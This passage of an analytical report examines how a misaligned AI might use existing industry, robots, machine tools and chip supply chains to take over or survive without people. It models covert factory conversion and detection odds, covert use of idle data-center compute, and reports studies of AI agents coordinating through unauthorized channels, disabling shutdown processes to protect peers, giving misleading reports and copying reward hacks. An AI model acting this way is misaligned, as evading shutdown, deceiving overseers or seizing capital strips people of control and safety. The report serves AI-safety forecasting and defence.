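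Combat would be much harder for the same machine. It would have to cross mud and rubble on a battery that lasts a few hours, and opponents could jam its radio link, cutting it off from the large model it relies on for its intelligence. Astra also pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is acceptable in repair work but too slow for combat.

Humanoids have a lower recovery fraction for war because cheaper equipment can do many of the same military jobs. If a $1,000 drone can scout as well as a $27,000 humanoid, the humanoid's recovery fraction for scouting is at most 0.04. Humanoids are more plausible as guards. The US company Foundation has reportedly shown the Department of Homeland Security a humanoid that navigates and detects people by itself and could be used to patrol the southern border. An AI that had already disarmed its opponents could use such robots to confine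 them.

In a long war, household and warehouse robots would be most useful well behind the front, loading trucks and assembling drones. This would free specialized machines and any cooperative people for work the robots could not do.

### Car plants that make robots

For any of these purposes, the AI would need far more humanoids than exist now. In AI 2027, converted factories help produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year, which is 200 times the forecast for 2026. Reaching that rate in two years would require output to double about every three months. If humanoid output kept tripling every year, it would get there around 2031. Bank of America forecasts only a tenth of that output for 2030.

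The scenario assumes that its special economic zones would break this trend and that car factories suit robot production. Binder's comparison of humanoids with cars partly supports the second assumption, because both use metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. A humanoid weighs perhaps a thirtieth as much as a car, so 12 million of them would use very little of the car industry's steel. Binder expects robot making to become an industry comparable to car making, and his model reaches tens of millions of robots within a few years.

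A car plant would contribute less to building humanoid robots than its suppliers would. Its largest machines stamp, weld and paint body panels, and a humanoid has no panels of that size. The building and the workforce would be more useful than the machinery, as they were at the General Motors plant that Grumman's officials visited in the war. The suppliers that make motors, wiring and electronics would have much less to change.

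Joints could be the tightest constraint. If each robot had 29 joints, like the G1, 12 million robots would need about 350 million joints a year, each with a motor, gears, bearings and sensors. An ordinary industrial arm has about six joints, so the 603,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 contained fewer than 4 million. Joint output would have to grow about a hundredfold. Apollo 2's hands would make this harder, since each hand has 22 directions of movement, many of which need their own small drives. Cars contain many electric motors, but a motor that raises a window needs far less precision than one in a robot's elbow.

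An AI could reduce the number of joints by choosing simpler robot bodies. A robot on wheels needs no legs, and Binder argues that simple actuators can do a lot when the controller is intelligent. An arm on a wheeled base could do much of the work in a new factory. But these robots would be suited to smooth floors, so the AI could not count on them to climb a transmission tower or work in a mine.

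The car maker Hyundai owns the robot company Boston Dynamics, but this has not yet led to a quick conversion. Hyundai has yet to deploy Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, Atlas, on a large scale, and a senior Hyundai official said in 2026 that the robot company was still unprofitable. That may change once the robots can do enough useful work to justify mass production. AI 2027 depends on this happening before the factories convert, since there would be little point in making a million robots a month if they could not do basic tasks such as grasping a plate. On present evidence, reaching a million a month by the end of 2028 looks too fast, though reaching that rate a few years later does not seem far-fetched.

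### Why machine tools matter

Machine tools make the gears and bearings in those joints, as well as the parts for other machine tools. Binder says the machine tools needed to build more robots are in short supply. Machine tools last for decades, so factories seldom buy new ones. This is the main reason they make up a small share of economic output, and it also means that a sudden expansion can raise demand for them enormously.

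Suppose an industry has 1,000 machine tools that last 20 years each. In a normal year it buys 50 to replace those that wear out. To double its stock in one year, it must buy 1,050, 21 times as many.

Toolmakers can escape the shortage by equipping themselves first. As an invented example, suppose each machine tool in their own plants can make the parts for four new ones a year, so they need about 13 to produce their usual 50 a year. If they keep every machine they make, their stock grows exponentially at a rate of four per year, and they can raise output 21-fold, to 1,050 a year, in ln(21) / 4 years, or about nine months. Their customers receive no machines during that time. The pattern resembles the wartime swing from a shortage of machine tools to a surplus.

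Many wars last less than nine months, so a large stock of existing machine tools would be worth much more than its price to an AI with a deadline.

Machine tools also make other equipment easier to convert, because they can produce the dies, fixtures and grippers that presses, welding cells and robots need for a new job. If an AI lost half its machine tools, its presses and robots would keep doing their present jobs, but converting them to new ones would take longer. The usable stock formula leaves out this effect, because it gives each asset a fixed recovery fraction and conversion time regardless of what else the AI has.

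## Whether the parts form a complete supply chain

A humanoid robot with 29 joints needs all 29 of them. A factory with a million control computers and 2.9 million joints can build 100,000 robots, and the other 900,000 computers are useless until someone makes more joints. Economists call such inputs complements. If production needs its inputs in fixed proportions, the scarcest one sets the output:

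output = min(*x*₁/*a*₁, *x*₂/*a*₂, …, *x*ₙ/*a*ₙ)

Each *x* is the amount of an input on hand, and each *a* is the amount needed to make one unit of output. The usable stock formula adds assets up instead, so it would count all one million computers as usable by an AI.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds a shortage of this kind in the robot industry. Most components would not limit production. The main exception is high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, which cap humanoid output at roughly 500,000 a year. The factories in AI 2027 make 24 times as many robots a year.

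Most industries can depart from fixed proportions, because engineers can often find substitutes. A robot with coarser gears, for example, may still carry boxes. Building another factory can also end a shortage, and this usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, according to Epoch AI. An AI that knew how to make the missing part might therefore lose only a year or two. It would have much more trouble replacing a part whose makers were gone and had never written down how they made it.

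### Closed sets of industries

A set of industries is closed if it makes every input it uses, apart from the raw materials and energy it gathers for itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, divide this into closure of matter, energy and information. The system must make and assemble all its own parts, power the work, and direct it. A 1980 NASA study of self-replicating lunar factories gives three practical tests: whether the factory can make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

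Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit had a nearly complete supply chain for cars. Ford shipped in ore, coal and rubber from its own mines and plantations, and the complex turned them into finished cars. But for the chain to be complete, the complex would also have had to make its own presses and furnaces, and the machines that make those. Freitas and Merkle cite a better example, the whole of American manufacturing, which could clearly produce more factories. However, that example includes the people who work in the factories, and the United States now imports most of its advanced chips.

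Suppose an AI's economy has only three industries, with these invented numbers:

| Industry | What it uses | What it makes each year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Power, robots, photoresist | 140 chips: 100 to replace failures in a data center of 1,000, 20 for new robots, 20 for power-plant controls |
| Robots | Power, robots, chips | 20 robots, to replace those that wear out |
| Power | Robots, chips | Electricity for all three industries |

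Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chip factories use to print circuits on silicon, may be a tiny part of a chip's cost, but the chip, robot and power industries all depend on it. If the chip industry makes its own, the three industries form a complete supply chain and can run for as long as their raw materials last. If people made it and they are gone, chip production stops once the stored photoresist runs out or spoils. Robot production stops next, because every new robot needs a chip. The power plants then fail as their controls and repair robots wear out.

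Engineers who design self-replicating factories call such inputs "vitamin parts", after the vitamins people must eat because their bodies cannot make them. Studies of space manufacturing concluded that some systems could reach 90 to 96 percent closure. For a lunar factory, 96 percent would be excellent because it would cut the cargo from Earth by a factor of 25, but an AI without people would have no one to supply the remaining 4 percent.

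Microchips top the list of vitamin parts because it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of them. Their small size also makes them easy to store, so an AI that expected to lose its chip factories could hoard chips beforehand. Photoresist is harder to hoard because it usually goes bad within a year or so.

### How long the existing machines would last

If a tenth of chips fail each year, close to the rate of serious faults at Meta, and nobody makes new ones, the share left after *t* years is 0.9 raised to the power *t*. Half remain after

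*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(0.9) ≈ 6.6 years

and a tenth remain after about 22 years.

The three-industry economy would decline faster if it kept its robots and power plants at full size, because it would have to take 40 chips a year from the data center to supply them, in addition to the chips the data center loses to failure. Half the data center would be gone in a little over four years and all of it in about twelve. Letting the other two industries shrink along with the data center would slow the decline.

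Chips would probably outlast much of the equipment around them. The grid could collapse within days without its operators, and batteries, fans and cooling pumps would wear out over the following years. If a third of the pumps failed each year and the AI had no spares, half would have failed after 1.7 years, leaving working chips it could not cool. Rooftop solar panels would last much longer, since manufacturers design them for 25 years or more of use.

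Robots could be the shortest-lived of all. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagined one whose elbow motor wears out after a week. A fleet of 10,000 such robots would need 520,000 new motors a year, compared with 10,000 if each motor lasted a year. An economy of long-lasting machines can therefore have a complete supply chain with much smaller factories.

### Cotra's milestones

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes closure of the supply chain as a forecasting milestone. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it and its machines could keep making more copies of the AIs indefinitely after every human suddenly died. In January 2026 she thought AIs might reach this point within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

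To meet this standard, the AIs would have to repair their machines, find new sources of power and materials as the old ones ran out, cope with pollution from their own factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra says AI systems clearly lacked these abilities when she wrote.

She forecasts a short timeline partly because she expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to automate quickly once AIs can handle every step of their own production. Automating will be faster and cheaper, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay it by more than a couple of years. The AI industry is not heavily regulated, and an AI company could take over the work of a supplier that was slow to automate.

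In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she replaced the single milestone with a scale that measures a sector's automation by what would happen to its output if all the people left.

| Milestone | What happens if people leave |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls, but not to zero |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if the AIs left |
| Supremacy | Output rises |

Farming has not reached even adequacy. Although yields would fall by well over 90 percent without machines, the machines would not run without farmers, and yields would then fall to zero. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner costs money and adds nothing to a computer's play.

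Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, the factories and equipment that make them, and power plants. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

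Research has sped up since. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes a METR investigation of Anthropic that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. This supports the first half of Cotra's forecast, but faster software research is weak evidence that robots will soon be able to service a chip factory.

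A fast-growing industry produces much more than it needs to replace failed equipment, so an adequate supply chain could be close to a self-sufficient one. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. If a tenth of the stock also fails each year, annual production is about 1.7 times the existing stock. An AI could then lose 94 percent of production when it lost the human workers and still replace every chip that failed. If the stock were growing by only 20 percent a year, the AI would have to keep a third of production going to do the same.

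### Lee's case for a much longer wait

Lee gives self-sufficiency less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. His view comes from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because of repairs and thin profits. Once somebody has a humanoid prototype that can do everything a person can, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

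Cotra and Lee disagree most about what is wrong with present humanoids. Cotra thinks the larger problem is their brains. Factories already make thousands of bodies, so an AI that could control them well would have many to use immediately. If everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough, she would extrapolate the growth in production, as analysts do for solar panels. Lee thinks that the robots' hands are still much worse than human hands, and that the machines use too much energy and break too often.

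The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, agrees with Lee about hands. Fortune (2026) reports that he argues current training methods will not make humanoids dexterous, and notes that a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch. On his own site, Brooks predicts that robot dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the common reply that robots may not need to copy the hand, just as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than the human eye.

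In the recent robot tests, the failures with dishes and laundry fit Lee's concern about hands, while Robocurve's gains from better control software fit Cotra's view. Lee allows that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. An AI building its own factories could design its machines that way.

He also expects people to remain useful because specialized robots are cheaper than humanoids. A company will bolt a robot to the floor, let it do 99 percent of a job, and pay a person to bring it parts and fix it when it breaks. An economy automated this way could be enormously productive and still need human workers. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will take over the remaining tasks, much as language models took over many kinds of intellectual work that specialized programs had never managed.

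### When a few people are enough

Nobody has counted how many people today's AI population depends on. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and she wants researchers to map the whole production chain and track the number as it falls. If the number were 30 million and machines took over 99 percent of the work evenly across that chain, 300,000 people would remain. Another 99 percent reduction would leave 3,000. At that point, she says, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could determine whether a takeover succeeds.

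AI can lower the number without new robots by directing untrained people through cameras and earpieces, as Cotra imagined. But Lee doubts the number would fall so far, because the remaining work is scattered across forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces as well as mines.

On Lee's view, an AI that took control in the next two decades would inherit industry that works only with people in it. It would have a strong reason to keep millions of them alive and working, and the value of a factory would depend heavily on their cooperation. On Cotra's view, the last missing parts of the supply chain matter most. In the three-industry example, doubling the data center to 2,000 chips would extend its life from about 12 years to 17, while an unstaffed photoresist plant would let it run indefinitely.

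### Chip factories and their suppliers

Lee's strongest argument for a long wait is a thought experiment in which everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault, and much of this knowledge isn't in any textbook.

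Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Lee questions how profitable it would be. He assumes that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to repair the machines, so replacing them might save salaries without making the factory much faster. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects, and a shortage of trained people is one obstacle to building factories elsewhere.

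The profit motive is a good reason to expect AI to learn the common tasks. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to learn to fix a fault that occurs once in five years, because a company can leave that to an experienced human worker. Trial and error is also riskier after a collapse. A company that ruins a machine while learning to repair it can order another, but an AI might be experimenting on one of the last in the world.

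Lithography machines, which print the circuits, are the hardest equipment to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers of advanced chips. ASML depends on two German companies, Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers. An AI that controlled every chip factory in Taiwan could run the machines already there, but to replace them it would also need all three companies' factories and their suppliers.

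The chain also includes materials. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles lined with very pure quartz, much of which comes from the area around one town in North Carolina. Japanese companies make most of the photoresist. Collier asked whether anyone would have much incentive to automate the thousands of obscure steps like these. Cotra again answered that general-purpose robots could move into small industries without a separate engineering effort for each.

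*One does not simply replace the humans* concludes that an AI would do better to keep people around, because it would otherwise have to take over everything from silicon mining to metal casting and final assembly, and the logistics alone would take a long time. The chain might be shorter if the AI accepted worse chips. Older designs do not need extreme-ultraviolet machines, and an AI without competitors could tolerate chips that used more power and ran fewer copies of it.

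### Starting again from a few chips

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) takes seriously an older scenario in which a small team's AI becomes superintelligent within days or months, using very little computing power. If a human-level mind needed only about one chip, an AI could survive with much less industry than Cotra or Lee assumes.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a scenario in which everyone has died and the only AI left is about as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. It has one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels, each of which supports another copy of the AI, and build more robots from scrap. He notes that crude robots without fingers, built by students for $20,000, can already vacuum and cook a meal. The AIs might not be able to make chips for a long time, but they would have plenty of old ones.

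He also expects a minimal chip industry to be much simpler than the existing one, which companies built to make chips cheaply at enormous scale. Electron beams can draw finer patterns than extreme-ultraviolet light, with much simpler machines. These machines are too slow for any company to use for mass production, but an AI could fill warehouses with them.

Engineers have sketched complete supply chains far smaller than the world economy. Freitas (1981) outlined a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton seed. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a 1995 proposal by Lackner and Wendt for a colony of specialized machines, called auxons, which would use sunlight, dirt and air to build more of themselves. Nobody has built either, and the difficulty of making microchips makes both less plausible.

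Scavenged chips might last long enough for the AIs to restart the chip factories. Of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025, about 2 million would still work after 22 years if a tenth failed each year, and about 240,000 after 42 years. If each chip ran one mind, even 240,000 would be a large engineering workforce. Even if Lee is right that restarting the factories would take decades, the AIs might have enough time, provided they could also keep the robots and solar panels working.

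A critic replied to Byrnes that people underestimate how much industry depends on fragile logistics. Without trade and repair crews, the critic argued, power would fail within two weeks and most other equipment within months. When Byrnes pointed out that his AI used off-grid solar panels, the critic accepted that the AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully. They still disagreed about computing, because the critic expected the first dangerous AIs to need large data centers, which a few rooftop panels could not power.

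Another objection is that robots built from scrap might get worse with each generation. Suppose each of 1,000 robots builds an average of 1.5 others before it breaks, and that this average falls by a fifth with each generation. The next generations would number 1,500, 1,800, about 1,730 and about 1,330, and the population would eventually die out. If the AI learned from its mistakes quickly enough to keep the average above one, the population would grow instead. Columbia Engineering's *Robot Metabolism* describes robots that can already grow and repair themselves by taking modules from other robots, but people made those modules.

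If Byrnes is right, an AI would value inherited industry mostly as a source of chips, solar panels and motors to salvage. The world already has these in large numbers, and whether a factory could change products would matter little. Slowing the buildout or making factories harder to convert would then delay the AI without stopping it.

If the critic is right, industry that is very useful to an AI would become far less useful within a few weeks if people stopped running it. The AI would have good reason to wait until people had automated the remaining steps. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes the AI building up its robots before it releases biological weapons, as it does in AI 2027. During the wait, people would still be operating the power plants and would have a chance to notice what was happening.

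## Who directs the machines

A factory that makes the robots an AI needs adds nothing to the AI's power if people decide where the robots go. The usable stock formula does not account for who directs the robots.

### Three arrangements of control

This report calls a plant "advised" if people run it and take an AI's advice on schedules, layouts and purchases; "stoppable" if an AI runs it but people can still stop it; and "captured" if an AI runs it and nobody else can. The equipment may be identical in all three cases.

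In a plant where the AI only advises, it has to persuade people to make any change it wants. It may be able to persuade them to do a great deal, as in AI 2027, where people build the special economic zones because they trust Agent-5's plans. But the AI needs a believable reason for every change, and a manager may still reject the change because it costs too much.

In a stoppable plant, the AI can start making something else without asking, but people may notice before it finishes. Suppose that in each month of an unauthorized conversion, people have a chance *h* of noticing and stopping it. If the conversion takes *T* months, then

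chance of finishing = (1 − *h*)^*T*

The table applies this to the invented economy from earlier, which had $33 billion of capital usable for war.

| Asset type | Conversion time (months) | Captured ($bn) | Stoppable, *h* = 10% ($bn) | Stoppable, *h* = 20% ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants | 1 | 8 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Machine tools | 9 | 16 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| General-purpose robots | 4 | 6 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
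| Bottling lines | 18 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 33 | 17.8 | 11.1 |

If the AI has a 20 percent chance of being discovered each month, it can expect about a third of what it would get from captured plants. Most of the loss is in machine tools, which take nine months to convert. For advised plants, the total could range from zero, if the managers refuse, to $33 billion, if they want the same weapons as the AI.

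The table probably overstates the value of stoppable plants. People who caught one conversion would inspect other plants, and they could still cut the power to a finished arms factory. An AI in that position would often do better to wait until nobody could stop it before converting any plants, roughly as Agent-5 does.

An AI that wanted to outlast people would rank the arrangements differently. If everyone were dead, a plant that people could stop would be as useful to it as one it had captured, because no one would be left to stop it. A plant that AI only advised would shut down without its human operators. A company that automates a power station but keeps a reliable off switch therefore makes the station less useful to an AI in a conflict, but more useful to one that plans to do without people.

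### What people can still stop

Workers can refuse an order, report it or walk out. Owners can cancel contracts, stop paying for electricity or call the police. A gas supplier can halt a power plant almost at once. Anyone who can reach a manual switch can use it without anyone else's cooperation.

Much of this depends on how many people are around. Suppose 200 people work at a plant, and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting an unexplained job. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 98 percent. With only five technicians, it falls to about 10 percent. On an empty site, the nearest person with a key to the switch might be an hour's drive away.

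Owners keep their powers after the workers leave, but they need other people or machines to carry out their decisions. Canceling a fuel contract stops the fuel only if someone other than the AI controls the supplier's trucks and valves. Stopping a plant can also become too harmful. Closing one robot factory for a day does little harm, but switching off the system that runs a region's grid could leave hospitals without power, so people would want strong evidence before doing it.

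A plant that people can stop can gradually become one that a misaligned AI controls, without anybody deciding that it should. Cotra's milestones do not measure this change, since a plant could reach supremacy while people kept full power to halt it. If Lee is right that automated factories will need human repairers for decades, those repairers will also be in a position to notice and refuse suspicious jobs.

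### Conversions that leave traces

The chance of discovery also depends on how visible the conversion is. Converting a car plant to weapons today would mean orders to toolmakers, unusual deliveries, idle production lines and complaints from customers whose cars hadn't arrived. Suppliers could notice the change even if the plant had no staff.

A misaligned AI could use a data center for its own ends. Customers would notice slower answers if the AI took much of the capacity. But if the chips are busy only 55 percent of the time, as ChinaTalk assumes for China, the AI could do a lot in the idle hours. The extra work would raise the electricity bill, but so would higher customer demand. The difficulty of detecting this use is one argument for chips that somebody can halt remotely.

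General-purpose robots are an intermediate case. Giving them new instructions changes nothing that a photograph would show, but robots that assemble drones need a supply of motors and batteries, and monitors in an industrial zone could watch for deliveries of these parts. In general, the features that make equipment quick to convert also make its conversion harder to see.

Visible conversion gives no protection if people approve of it, as both governments do in AI 2027.

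### Buterin's response and Kokotajlo's reply

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in a response to AI 2027 that defenders would have capable AI too. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it in the comments.

Buterin's main objection is that AI 2027 gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though it forecasts cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and a modest boost to immunity 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings. He also expects advanced AI to make critical software very hard to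 hack, and he wants people to have their own AIs to help them resist manipulation. These defenses would not have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that was already in a strong position.

Buterin sets three conditions for success. Local authorities outside the leading AI's control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking, and it must not have persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless.

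Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, including a biological one, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario. But he thinks that by 2028 no trustworthy competitor would be left to build the defenses, because the leading companies would have bought, partnered with or crushed the others. So new defensive tools would come from the AIs of OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, or from systems derived from them, and these AIs would sabotage anything that threatened their plans.

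He also distinguishes surviving an attack from winning a war. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots built by the automated industries of the United States and China. In such a war, the amount of industry each side directs matters more than the quality of its filters.

Buterin assumes that a trustworthy AI exists not far behind the leader, and that separate authorities direct their own machines. Kokotajlo assumes that control of industry concentrates quickly, that a company careful enough to build a trustworthy AI would fall more than three months behind, and that misaligned AIs would make a deal with each other. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI.

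Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The industrial explosion*, replied that a six-month lag seems tolerable when physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. The slow start of America's new wartime aircraft plants supports his point about factories, but his reply is weaker for data centers, where six months is a very long time.

Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether people would notice an AI holding back. Davidson proposed asking the AI for its 50 best ideas for defensive technology and comparing them with a list from human experts. A great idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo expected the AI to run many showy projects that would not stop it, and he doubted that people would agree on what any missing projects proved. I find Kokotajlo more convincing, because a filter factory that nobody builds leaves no orders or idle production lines to investigate.

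### Capital divided among rival systems

If rival developers' systems each direct part of an economy, no single system controls all its capital. Suppose five systems each run a fifth of the $33 billion usable for war. If only one were misaligned, it would have $6.6 billion and could face $26.4 billion controlled by the others. It also matters how the capital is divided by industry. A fifth of every industry might form a small but complete supply chain, while an AI that ran all the chip factories and no power plants would have to bargain for electricity.

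Division helps less if the systems share faults. If each of the five had a 20 percent chance of being misaligned, independently of the others, the chance that all five were would be about 0.03 percent. If any misalignment came from a flaw they all shared, the chance would be 20 percent. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, found that when 105 models from more than twenty labs had to name a tree, 95 percent of the answers were "oak". That makes shared flaws more plausible, but similar answers to a trivial question are weak evidence that the systems would agree to seize power.

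Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them would not instead make a deal with people and inform on the rest, since people can offer contracts that courts enforce, while AIs planning to break the law can rely only on each other's promises. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or that they could tell which AI's accusations were true.

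### Evidence from 2026 on coordination

AI agents have already coordinated without permission outside a laboratory game. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models, running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test, communicated through unauthorized channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that some agents justified continuing the attack by pointing out that their peers were too. He also describes unsanctioned coordination among copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In each case, all the agents came from one developer.

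Even copies of one model do not always act together. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies took each other for saboteurs and began sabotaging each other in return. But among copies of Mythos 5, 98 percent of the conflicts ended in a truce. In several runs they held a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their own instructions. Finnveden's coalition would need a similar way to settle rival claims, though there is much more at stake in dividing a planet than in choosing a programming language.

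Evidence across developers is more mixed. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested, from American and Chinese companies, acted to protect another AI model without being told to, in some cases by disabling shutdown processes. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) points out that an AI manager might therefore give misleading reports on the agents it supervises. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai suggests that the models may be copying human protectiveness. That would be a poor basis for a lasting conspiracy, but people can't use a disabled shutdown process, whatever the model's motive for disabling it.

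Other findings suggest that models' loyalty often does not extend beyond their own developer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models favor a consensus of AI peers but discount the views of out-groups. Earlier studies reviewed in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models can favor output from their own model family, and that Claude models can favor Anthropic.

Games with payoffs give a more direct test. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers. The models were about equally good at coordination games, in which both players gain by matching their choices. In games where a player could profit by betraying the other, cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent, and the developer predicted it better than the model's size did. Google's Gemini 3 Pro usually cooperated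 for nine rounds and always defected in the tenth and last, when nobody could punish it. A takeover would resemble a last round if the winners no longer needed each other. But the strongest models in the study played only against preset strategies, so their results are weak evidence of how they would treat one another.

Studies of price-fixing suggest that mixing AI systems weakens collusion but doesn't reliably end it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) put AI pricing agents from different vendors in the same market. The market was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market only when every firm used a different model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairing a larger model with a smaller one increased the time they took to settle on a high price from 195 rounds to 458, but hardly lowered the price. The two models were closely related, so the pairing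 is a weak test of rivalry between developers.

Davidson's hope for an informer also has some support. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Most models readily copied a teammate's accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In a related experiment with an OpenAI model, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2.

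Those agents had little to gain by cheating, whereas misaligned AIs that could gain a share of the world's industry might ignore a warning. For now, it seems reasonable to count capital under rival systems as worth less to any one AI than the same capital under a single system, but not to assume that the rivals would cancel each other out. This discount should shrink if the developers merge or if many factories come to run on the same model.

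## Composition versus scale of growth

A misaligned AI can do far more with an economy full of machine tools than with one of the same size full of houses and restaurants. But it could use the few machine tools in the second economy to build more, so the difference would shrink over time. The faster an economy can rebuild itself around capital goods, the less its initial composition matters.

### The fastest possible growth

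In his 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates his figure of roughly one doubling a year from input-output tables, the same kind of accounts that economists used to study disarmament. He assumes that robots and AI do all the work that people do now, and that every industry otherwise keeps its present methods. Growth then depends on how fast machines, buildings and power plants can produce more of themselves.

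In the earlier equation, *x* = *Ax* + *d*, everything that final buyers took went into *d*. Binder divides this into three parts:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *Bẋ* + *c*

*Dx* is the output that replaces worn-out equipment, and *c* is consumption. *B* lists the equipment and buildings that each industry must own for every dollar of its annual output. Since *ẋ* is the rate at which output is rising, *Bẋ* is the new capital that growth requires. To find the maximum growth rate, Binder sets consumption to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate *g*:

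(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*

The left side is the output that remains after industries use up their inputs and replace worn-out equipment. The right side is the new capital they need to grow at rate *g*. Only one mix of industries balances the two sides with positive output in every industry. That mix is the maximum-growth composition, and its growth rate is the fastest the economy can sustain.

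Suppose an economy has only one industry, which owns $125 of machines and makes $100 of machines a year. It uses up $20 of them as parts and $10 to replace old ones, which leaves $70 to add to its stock. It therefore grows at 70/125, or 0.56 a year, and doubles in ln(2)/0.56 years, or about 15 months.

The real calculation covers 398 US industries. It uses tables for 2017, official records of what each industry owns and how fast those assets wear out, and Census surveys of how fully plants use their capacity. The table gives the maximum annual growth rate as Binder adds complications one at a time.

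| What the model includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, doubling every nine months to 1.2 years before consumption. Robots and computing slow growth only a little because they are a small part of the capital the economy needs. Even if both cost ten times as much, the growth rate with plants running around the clock would fall only from 0.79 to 0.46.

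Construction delays matter more, because an economy that could double in ten months forgoes more than a doubling of output on any capital that sits in a half-built factory for two years. If every structure tied up its materials for that long, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49. Binder's central assumption is a six-month delay. He points out that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and that materials wait on average only about half the construction time because builders use them gradually.

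Metal ores would hardly slow growth, but oil might, because building enough capital for a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. With plants running around the clock and no construction delays, the growth rate would be 0.50 if nuclear plants supplied all the energy and 0.45 if solar panels with four hours of battery storage did. Four hours is too little for a grid that runs only on solar power, so the solar figure is probably optimistic for today's technology.

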